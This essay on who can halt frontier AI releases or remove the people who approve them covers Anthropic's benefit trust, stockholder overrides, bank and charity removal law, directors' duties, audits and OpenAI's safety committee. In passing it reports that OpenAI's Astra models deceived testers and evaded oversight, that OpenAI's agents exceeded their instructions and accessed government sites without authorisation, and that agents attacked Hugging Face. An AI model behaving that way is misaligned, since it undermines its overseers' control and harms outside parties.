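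However, the directors whom the trustees elect can have a stake in Anthropic. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Hastings has 9,410 restricted shares, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million worth in the offering. Liddell was considering a purchase of about $3 million. Neither holding gives a director an obvious reason to be reckless, and both men could defend theirs with the usual argument for paying directors in stock. But delaying a major model could lower the share price, and the directors, who would have to vote for the delay, are more exposed to that price than the trustees are.

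### From the trustees to a release

Suppose Dario Amodei planned to release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous. The trustees could not block it themselves. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. Nor does it give them a direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, credits the trust with being able to stop company decisions. On the disclosed terms, it could do so only by working through the board, in up to six steps:

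1. The trustees learn of the planned release and agree to oppose it.
2. They ask the directors they elected to intervene, and remove any who refuse.
3. They find replacements and elect them.
4. The board votes to order the chief executive to hold the model back.
5. If he refuses, the board dismisses him and appoints a successor.
6. The successor cancels or changes the release.

If the sitting directors agree with the trustees and the chief executive obeys, steps 3, 5 and 6 are unnecessary. The trustees then decide, they talk to the directors, and the board votes.

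The trustees may not hear about a release in time. Anthropic has to notify them in advance of certain major actions, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example, but letting customers use a model on Anthropic's own servers doesn't obviously count as a transfer. Anthropic promised in an earlier version of its safety framework to share capability test results with the trust, and Morley and colleagues describe a broad right to request information. But the trustees have to know what to ask for, and Anthropic may withhold some material, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

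The board vote could be close. With all seven seats filled, the four directors elected by the trust can outvote the other three only if they stay together. While the fourth seat was empty, the trust's directors had three votes out of six, and so no majority. Under the certificate of incorporation in force before the listing, loops reports, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but he might well have been able to settle a tied vote on a model's release in his own favour.

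The legal formalities need not take long. Delaware law lets stockholders act by written consent unless the company's charter forbids it, so the trustees might be able to replace a director by signing a document. A board can meet by video within a day or two. Finding qualified, willing directors without conflicts of interest takes much longer. Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had elected, left the board in May 2026, and in early October the trust had still not replaced him. This suggests that replacing the leadership could take several days without a search for suitable directors and several months with one. By then the model would probably be in use, and the new leadership would be deciding whether to withdraw it.

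The trustees could save time by agreeing on reserve candidates before they need them. They could also choose directors who would act without prompting, which is probably the trust's best route to safer releases. The Standard reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, so two of the trust's choices are already close to the decisions that matter most. However, it also reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that handles board nominations. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that work but exempts companies where one holder controls the voting power, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust.

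So far, the trust's only publicly known actions are appointments. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test of a company like Anthropic will come when the public benefit becomes costly. For the trust, passing that test would mean removing a director or backing a delay that hurt the company's revenue. Executives who doubt that the trustees would go that far have less reason to fear them, however strong the trust's powers are on paper.

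### Whether stockholders can override the trustees

Critics have suspected since 2023 that the trust's power could be taken away as soon as the trust used it. That year, Anthropic and its lawyers published the first accounts of how the trust could be changed. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its majority on the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and defended it by saying the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. The required supermajority would rise as the trust's power grew.

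The critics replied that nobody could judge the failsafe without knowing how large a supermajority it needed, since a few big investors might own enough stock to use it. In 2024 they added that investors might not have to vote, because trustees who expected to lose their powers might avoid doing anything investors disliked. They asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. They also had no way to check whether the trust was gaining seats on schedule.

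Some of Anthropic's investors and customers had the opposite worry. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not. Israel also said that Amazon and Google, two of the company's biggest investors, held no voting shares and would not count towards a supermajority. This addressed the fear that those two companies could dismantle the trust by themselves, but it did not identify who could.

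Some figures have since emerged from an earlier certificate of incorporation, though the source is weak. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), a page of machine-checked claims, puts the threshold at 75% of the relevant voting power until November 2025. An alternative route required majorities of the founders' and preferred investors' stock. Another entry in Longterm Wiki (2026) gives 85% from that date, again with an alternative based on the founders' stock. These terms would fit the lawyers' description of a threshold that rises over time.

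Anthropic amended the certificate in September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that would let other stockholders override the trust. Stockholders could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. loops infers that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was still private in early October. An unpublished voting agreement might also commit the trust to electing directors in a particular way.

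The listing prospectus allows for the trust's power to change. It says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, and it provides for the possibility that the Class T share no longer exists or belongs to somebody else. Anthropic says this would "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus sets separate conditions for amending the terms of the Class T share, but Libnanews doesn't give the majority required, so it is unclear whether the 85% threshold survived.

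If it did, outside investors could not override the trust unless some of the founders joined them. After the listing, each founder has about 1.6% of the total voting power through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express. The seven together have about 11%, and the Class F share brings them to roughly 61%. All other stockholders would have about 39%, far short of 85%. Even if the vote counted only Class A shares, the founders would own about 22% of them, enough to keep everyone else below 85%.

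The founders couldn't reach 85% alone either. On the first way of counting, they would need about three-fifths of the votes held by everyone else. But investors might readily support them if the trustees had just dismissed a successful chief executive or shelved a profitable model. Class N stock would give large partners little say in such a vote, although the shares generally become voting stock if a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

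Investors acting alone therefore look much less able to override the trust than critics feared in 2023 and 2024. The more likely threat now comes from the founders, who run the company, elect the other directors and could supply most of the votes for an override if the failsafe still exists. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Anthropic's description of them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but the trust would be most useful if it stopped being true. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by plainly stating the threshold for an override and whose votes count towards it.

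The company can also enforce the terms of the trust in court, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public. The stockholders could sue trustees who exceeded their powers, but a member of the public who thought the trustees had been too timid about a dangerous model would have no clear way to make them act.

### Removal by public authorities

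Governments have long removed people from positions of responsibility in banks and charities. The laws that allow this don't cover AI developers as such, but they show what removal by a public authority involves. In the United States, the main law for banks is section 1818(e) of Title 12 of the US Code, which lets a federal bank regulator remove a director, officer or employee from a bank and bar that person from the industry.

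The regulator has to prove three things. The first is misconduct, which can be a breach of the law, a breach of fiduciary duty or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. The second is that, because of the misconduct, the bank lost money or probably will, its depositors' interests suffered or could suffer, or the person gained. The third is that the misconduct involved personal dishonesty or showed a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The regulator can't use this power to remove a banker who makes a disastrous loan in good faith, even though that banker may deserve to lose the job.

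The accused person gets formal notice, a hearing before an administrative judge and the right to appeal to a federal court. If the bank or its depositors need protection in the meantime, the regulator can suspend the person, and a court can lift the suspension. In recent years, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency have together issued dozens of removal and prohibition orders a year, in an industry of more than 4,000 insured banks. They issued more after the 2008 financial crisis. Many orders concern junior staff who stole from their employer and had already left.

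Orders against the heads of large banks are rare and slow. Public anger and pressure from Congress forced John Stumpf to resign as chief executive of Wells Fargo in October 2016, after employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. He accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty more than three years later, in January 2020.

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, a firm can't appoint someone to a designated senior role until regulators have approved the person as "fit and proper", based on their honesty, competence and financial soundness. The firm must also write down what each senior manager is responsible for, so that managers can't blame one another when something goes wrong. Regulators rarely refuse an application formally, partly because firms tend to withdraw those that look likely to fail.

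If the firm then breaks the rules, the regulators can act against the manager responsible for that part of the business. They must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. This is easier to prove than wilful disregard, and it can apply to technical decisions. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. Five years later, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank's supplier was ready. To judge him, the authority still had to examine the decision closely, working out what he knew and what he should have asked.

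The British regulators can also withdraw a manager's approval or ban the person from the industry, but they often settle for less. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job until 2021. The Financial Conduct Authority later sought to ban him over a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. The regulators' willingness to leave him in post in 2018 suggests that even an overseer with a clear power of removal may hesitate to use it on the head of a major company.

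Charities have no stockholders who could vote out bad directors, so state attorneys general represent the public. They generally have to ask a court to remove a director. Section 5223 of California's Corporations Code lets the attorney general seek removal for fraudulent or dishonest acts, gross abuse of authority or breach of a director's duties. The court can also bar the director from re-election for a period. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, overseen by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. An attorney general can't use this kind of charity law to remove Anthropic's directors, because Anthropic is a for-profit company.

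In August 2020, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, used similar powers to sue leaders of the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights nonprofit. The NRA's chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, resigned in January 2024, just before the trial. A jury found that he had misused the organisation's money, and in July 2024 a judge barred him from paid office there for ten years. The case concerned private jets and personal expenses, which a jury can judge without expert knowledge. Proving that a director had been reckless about a technical risk would probably be harder.

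Under the terms disclosed so far, Anthropic's trustees don't have to prove misconduct to replace a director. They could act before any harm occurred, because they had lost confidence in the director's judgment. A public authority would struggle to remove someone on those grounds, and for good reason, since a government that could dismiss executives at will could use that power against its critics. But a court order or a regulator's ban binds the company whatever its stockholders think, while stockholders may be able to change the charter and agreements that give the trust its authority.

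## The case for leaving decisions to the company's board

Some people think outsiders should neither overturn a company's release decisions nor replace the people who make them. They want the company to decide what it releases, its directors to answer for the decision, and outsiders to check that the directors are doing their job. A minimal version of this view comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump administration AI czar, who says AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves, according to CBS News. A stronger version of the argument is that companies left alone may cut corners, but company law, audits and disclosure can stop them.

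Supporters of leaving decisions to the board point out that a company knows its own model best. Its staff trained the model, tested versions that outsiders never saw, and can tell a new problem from a familiar one. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains that California's 2025 law on the most capable models, SB 53, relies on developers to design their own precautions because they hold much of the relevant expertise. In return, developers have to disclose their evidence so that the state can check it. Few directors are engineers, and most do the job part-time, but they can question anyone who works for the company, and managers can't withhold documents from them as trade secrets.

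A board also has authority over everything the company does. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers update their models almost weekly, so a ruling on one version may soon be out of date. Ball, a policy researcher who has since joined OpenAI, wants governments to regulate the whole firm, including its research practices and the models it uses only in-house. In 2026, the incidents in which OpenAI's agents went rogue happened largely during internal evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. A body that reviewed only releases would have had no say over those evaluations. OpenAI's board did have a say, and the incidents happened anyway, so wide authority does little good unless the directors use it.

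### Political control of releases

An official who can block a release can do so for reasons unrelated to safety. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the US government has spent 2026 defining the duties of AI companies without defining its own powers. No specific statute tells the executive when it may act against a model. The executive doesn't have to meet a threshold or publish its reasons, and developers can't appeal. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato suspects "jawboning", in which officials threaten sanctions to get a company to make a nominally voluntary agreement. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported in August that the government was not publishing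 its rules for the most capable models, so a developer that hasn't seen them can't easily show that it has followed them.

Cato also fears for free speech. People use AI to write, argue and make art, and the First Amendment protects much of this. A president who disliked a model's politics could call the model unsafe, and without published reasons the company would struggle to prove the real motive. Cato notes that the Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack while planning to treat ideological bias in AI as a deceptive practice, which would have the same agency policing both a developer's safety and its politics.

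American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, orders that forbid speech before it is published. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed publication would harm national security. An order to hold back a model would look similar if courts regarded the model as speech, which they haven't settled. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A year later another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. An order against a model that breaks into hospital networks is closer to the DVD case, while an order against a model with unwelcome opinions is closer to the Pentagon Papers case. The free-speech objection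 is therefore strong against a vague power over "unsafe" models and much weaker against a power confined to weapons and cyberattacks.

Legislators could also answer much of Cato's complaint about undefined power by defining the power. Under both the European Commission's powers and Anthropic's draft bill, officials need stated grounds to act and the developer can go to court. Cato asks for limits on the government's role, which is compatible with narrow review. A defender of the board who wants to rule out all review has to argue that officials would abuse even a well-drafted power. That is plausible, because an agency that can suspend a company's main product has leverage over the company in every other dispute, and courts rarely get to examine a threat made in private.

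However, the government applied the pressure that Cato describes without any law on reviewing releases. If Congress left every release decision to the board, officials could still use export controls and contracts to press companies. Cato goes too far in claiming that a company cannot take the government to court, since it can still bring a constitutional claim. But Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law that judges ordinarily use to review federal agencies' actions, so the company would have fewer grounds than usual. A statute with clear limits might protect developers better than having no statute, as is the case now.

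### What directors owe, and to whom

The commercial arms of OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. Under its business judgment rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves before making a decision, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision was in the company's interest. A stockholder who challenges the decision must produce evidence against one of these presumptions, for instance that a director stood to gain personally. Without such evidence, the court doesn't consider whether the decision was wise.

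The process test is also lenient, because directors fail it only through gross negligence. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, who had approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. The state's legislature responded the next year by letting companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies now do so. Suppose a board reads every safety report on a model, questions the staff who wrote them and approves a release that turns out to be disastrous. The directors have almost certainly met their duty of care. If they had approved the release in ten minutes without reading anything, they would probably have breached that duty but might still owe no damages.

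Judges defend the rule by saying that they know less about business than directors do, and that any failed decision looks foolish in hindsight. Both reasons apply to AI, since a judge is poorly placed to say whether safeguards against cyberattacks were good enough. But the rule developed for directors who took risks with the money of stockholders, who chose to invest and can spread their money across many companies. The people a dangerous model might harm never agreed to the risk and can't reduce it by diversifying.

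Directors also have a duty to monitor the company, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 Delaware case. Under that opinion and later rulings, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. A breach counts as bad faith, so the company can't exempt directors from paying damages for it.

For years almost all such claims failed. Then in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let stockholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject. In 2021 a judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

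Catastrophic risk is as central to a developer of frontier models as food safety is to an ice-cream company. OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees, so it would be hard to claim that their boards had no system for monitoring it. A claim that directors read a warning and did nothing is more promising. But Delaware courts have mostly applied directors' duty to monitor to breaches of the law. In 2009 a judge dismissed the main claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of the coming mortgage crisis, because he regarded these as signs of business risk. A court might also dismiss claims over a reckless release that broke no law. SB 53 narrows this gap by making it unlawful for a large developer to break its own published safety framework. Directors who learn of such a breach and ignore it are tolerating illegal conduct, which the duty covers.

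The public can't enforce these duties. Stockholders bring monitoring claims on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Under Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, directors owe no duty to outsiders just because the company's purpose or conduct affects them. Only stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against that purpose, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic has been listed since November, so a single pension fund could easily qualify. OpenAI's stock is still privately held, so its stockholders need the full 2%. That stake costs billions of dollars, and few of them have one.

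Even a stockholder who qualifies to sue will probably lose. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duty if they were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares doesn't normally make a director interested. Stockholders are also at least as likely to complain that the board held back a profitable model as that it released a dangerous one. The law mainly helps boards that already want to be cautious, by protecting directors against the first complaint, and does very little to make a reckless board careful.

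### Outside checks without a veto

Outside checks can supply some of the information that directors need to act and stockholders need to sue. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to repeat its cyberattack tests after every major update, then skips them for one update. The consequences depend on which check uncovers the lapse.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives all the reports. The companies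 also agreed to meet to develop common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord currently has no common auditor or single testing method.

If the auditor discovered the skipped tests, it would report them to the committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's requirement that the committee "ensure any issues identified are remediated". The accord gives nobody outside the company a way to step in if the committee does nothing, although the signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify" the steps in law. Even a voluntary audit could produce the evidence that a monitoring claim usually lacks, because directors who have received an auditor's written warning can't later tell a court that they knew nothing.

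SB 53 legally requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects certain employees who report dangers, and they may be the most likely to know about a skipped test. Because the developer broke its own framework, California's attorney general could sue it for up to $1 million per violation, but the state couldn't use SB 53 to halt the release. A million dollars is trivial compared with a leading model's revenue, so the law probably influences companies more through publicity and the directors' duty to monitor than through fines. Courts can also block disclosure laws under the First Amendment, as a federal appeals court did in 2024 with parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation.

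Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. Under SB 53, outsiders may never learn of the skipped tests unless an employee comes forward or something goes wrong, but an annual auditor would have a reason to look for them. The auditor would record the lapse but could not stop a release. The company would have to correct the lapse, and the state would have to decide whether to pursue it as a breach of the law. Because the product changes almost weekly, the company may have replaced the model it failed to test by the time the auditor arrives.

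California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would reward developers for accepting checks. Private bodies approved by the attorney general would certify developers' models, and a certified developer would gain a defence against lawsuits over harm the model caused. Ball's proposal is similar, but it limits the protection to cases in which a customer misused the model. After the skipped tests, the certifying body could withdraw its certificate. The developer could keep selling the model but would lose its defence in court, which might cost it far more than a fine. Ball wants several such bodies to compete on cost and method, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. That race is a real danger, because a developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. The defence also weakens liability, one of the few outside pressures a developer already faces.

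AB 1405, another California bill introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state and meet rules on their independence, and would let members of the public report them for misconduct. If an auditor noticed the skipped tests and left them out of its report to please a client, someone could report the auditor, but the bill would have no direct effect on the model.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

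Defenders of the company's own judgment can point to OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a costly choice that no outsider is known to have ordered. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026. It had planned to launch the model in October. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* reports that OpenAI designed the model to handle more complex tasks without human help and expected to build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor but less likely to give up on a task.

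OpenAI made the announcement the day before its annual developer conference. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. Developers have shown restraint in other cases too. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations, and OpenAI partially paused work on the original Astra in August. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) suggests that this pause may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

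OpenAI has not said publicly who decided to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company's researchers raised the concerns that led to the delay. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press. Under OpenAI's published procedure, Sam Altman or his delegate would have made the decision. It is not publicly known whether the board or its safety committee took part. The delay is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's staff and managers can hold back a product, but it does little to show that the board holds them to account.

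Outside pressure may also have helped. The previous week OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump. A company under that much scrutiny has commercial reasons to be careful, and might be less careful once the scrutiny fades.

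It is unclear how much OpenAI gave up. The Business Times reports that the company scrapped the release, while NPR calls it a delay. Jackson adds that OpenAI will use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it works on the failings. ITPro notes that the company did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, and most of its trouble with agents had occurred during internal testing. The earlier GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market, although the UK's AI Security Institute reported, on the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, that it had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held both models to the same standard.

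Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve the model but calls it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company for such decisions. Developers that have fallen behind, such as Google and Meta, have even more reason than OpenAI to ignore a warning. A defender of the board could reply that an outside reviewer would at best have reached the same result, and that Google and Meta have since signed the accord. But the accord is voluntary, and Jackson worries that a less scrupulous or more desperate company may make the next decision.

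### Sound procedures and poor judgment

Critics also doubt that audits and committees improve decisions. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* makes this argument about companies that use AI systems. A company may approve a system to support its staff's decisions and then find that the staff defer to it so much that it makes the decisions. The approval, the audit trail and the risk register entry all remain in order, although the system now does a job that nobody reviewed. A developer could similarly approve a model as a chatbot, give it access to email a month later and let it run programs a month after that. It could complete the paperwork for each change without anyone asking whether the combination was safe.

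An audit may not catch this, because under the accord the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". A company whose controls were designed to do too little could still get a clean report. A court applying the business judgment rule will also accept a bad decision if the directors reached it properly. A board could therefore satisfy both its auditor and a judge while taking a risk that most outsiders would reject.

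The quality of the directors' information is another weakness. Caputo pointed out in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024) that if OpenAI's preparedness team found a risk and the advisory group, which management appoints, disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The directors might follow every step correctly and still base their decision on information that management had shaped.

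Defenders of board accountability reply that these are reasons to improve the procedures. Erpenbach agrees that firms need approvals and audits, and wants boards to also check regularly whether a system is still doing the job they reviewed. She thinks a major update might justify reopening the approval. Caputo would have the board ratify appointments to the safety groups, protect their members from dismissal, and fund the groups with money that doesn't depend on the company's growth. His changes are more important, because experts who can safely contradict the chief executive can tell the directors that a decision is unwise even when the company has followed its procedures. Caputo accepts that these changes would slow the company down and take resources from other work, and he thinks some external regulation would still be necessary.

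Defenders can add that an outside reviewer may have poor judgment too. A regulator who wrongly blocks a type of safeguard or model affects every developer at once, while a board's mistake affects only one company's products. This is a good argument about ordinary mistakes, where customers can go to a competitor and other developers can learn from the failure, but it is much weaker for a release that helps someone start an epidemic, because the harm would spread beyond the company's customers. A well-informed board that followed every procedure could still wrongly approve such a release, and none of these audits or disclosure laws would let anyone outside the company stop it.

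## The case for combining review and removal

An overseer with only the power of review could stop a release, but the people who approved it would go on to prepare the next one. If the overseer could only remove those people, it might not replace them until the public was already using the model. With both powers, it could stop the release first and then take its time deciding whether to replace the people who approved it.

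Each power also makes the other more credible. If a reviewer can block releases but can't have anyone dismissed, a chief executive who dislikes a ruling can resubmit the model a month later with small changes, or send the reviewer less detailed reports. The reviewer can only block the model again, and has to search for its weaknesses from scratch each time. If the reviewer can also have the chief executive dismissed, these tactics become risky, because a chief executive who hides a bad test result might lose the job as well as the release.

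An overseer that can only dismiss people is unlikely to do so over one doubtful release, and the chief executive knows this. The power to delay a release gives the overseer a proportionate response and also creates evidence. After three delays for the same failing, the overseer has documents showing what the chief executive knew and when, which are a much better basis for a dismissal than general unease.

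The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made a general version of this argument in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They pictured a regulator's sanctions as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, warnings and fines above it, and the loss of a licence at the top. In their view, regulators can do most of their work by persuasion if firms know that refusing to cooperate will bring harsher sanctions. A regulator whose only sanction is drastic has less influence, because firms don't expect it to use that sanction. But gradual escalation assumes that society can survive the early breaches. An overseer of AI models would sometimes have to order a halt first and work out afterwards who was to blame.

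### The powers of OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI comes close to this design. Its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, can remove the company's directors, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the foundation's board can stop a release. OpenAI confirmed both powers in October 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, with prompting OpenAI to change the plan. Jennings then issued a Statement of No Objection in return for commitments from OpenAI. OpenAI also signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which sets out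 most of the same commitments in more detail.

The foundation's power over directors comes from a special class of shares called Class N common stock. As long as it holds these shares, the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The memorandum lists no misconduct that the foundation would have to prove before removing a director. The foundation has no direct power over the chief executive, so it would have to act through the directors, as Anthropic's trustees would.

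Other stockholders can also remove directors, but they can't choose the replacements. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that campaigned against the original plan, says that removal takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow ownership and the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the removal would need about 90% of the remaining shares. Investors would therefore find it hard to remove a director for being cautious without the foundation's agreement.

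The SSC's power over releases is unusually broad. OpenAI agreed that the company and the foundation would sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". For example, if tests put a model below OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks, the committee could still block its release because the model deceived users or the tests looked unreliable. The committee can review a release on its merits, without the compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe that California's proposed emergency orders would require.

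It is less clear whether a release can go ahead if the committee does nothing. An approval right would normally require the company to wait for a yes. But under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is older than the memorandum, a release goes ahead unless the board intervenes. The memorandum ties the approval right to the practice before the restructuring, but outsiders can't easily find out what that practice was, because the committee's authority comes from an unpublished board resolution of September 2024.

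The agreements also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because a delay would upset investors would be breaking this rule, but that would be hard to prove. The director could reply that an early release spreads the benefits of AI, or that the revenue pays for safety research. The rule is probably more useful to a director who wants to hold a model back, because investors can't complain that the director neglected their profits.

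The committee should also have good information. Its chair must sit only on the foundation's board, but can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives everything its directors receive, including safety information. The company must give the foundation, free of charge, the staff and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. In principle, the foundation could therefore insist on a team of engineers to help the committee examine each model.

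### What the attorneys general can do

The role of the attorneys general is to make sure the foundation does its job. They cannot halt a model or dismiss a director on their own authority. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

Under the memorandum, Bonta's office can meet members of the foundation's board twice a year and the company's senior executives every quarter. The foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a weakening of the foundation's power to appoint directors. He can hire experts to study such a change at the foundation's expense. He gets no such notice of a model release. If he believes that OpenAI has broken the agreement, he can take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

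Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also intervene if the foundation kept directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. The attorneys general could accuse the foundation's directors of breaching their duties, but a court would have to establish why the directors acted as they did. That would take months, so the case would rarely stop the disputed model, though it might lead to better oversight of later ones.

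California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, which also apply to companies with no charity above them. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, and that it has already strengthened its safeguards. Four months after the attack, the state was still only asking for an order. Bonta also named the foundation as a defendant, and an overseer that can both halt models and replace directors will struggle to argue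 that it could not have intervened.

### The safety committee's record

When Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024, OpenAI announced that its members included Sam Altman, whose decisions the committee was supposed to check. Altman left later that year. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that the committee had four members in November 2025. Kolter was the chair, and the other three, including Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, also sat on OpenAI's board. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held up or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

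Kolter answered that question under oath in May 2026, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript. He testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that its questions and requests for data before a final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back.

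This is the best public evidence that the committee's power is real. The coalition points out, however, that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used it. Without knowing which models the committee delayed, and for how long, outsiders can't tell whether it prevented anything serious. The lack of resistance could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it asks only for delays that cause them little trouble. The testimony also covers only review, because the foundation is not publicly known to have removed any of the company's directors over safety.

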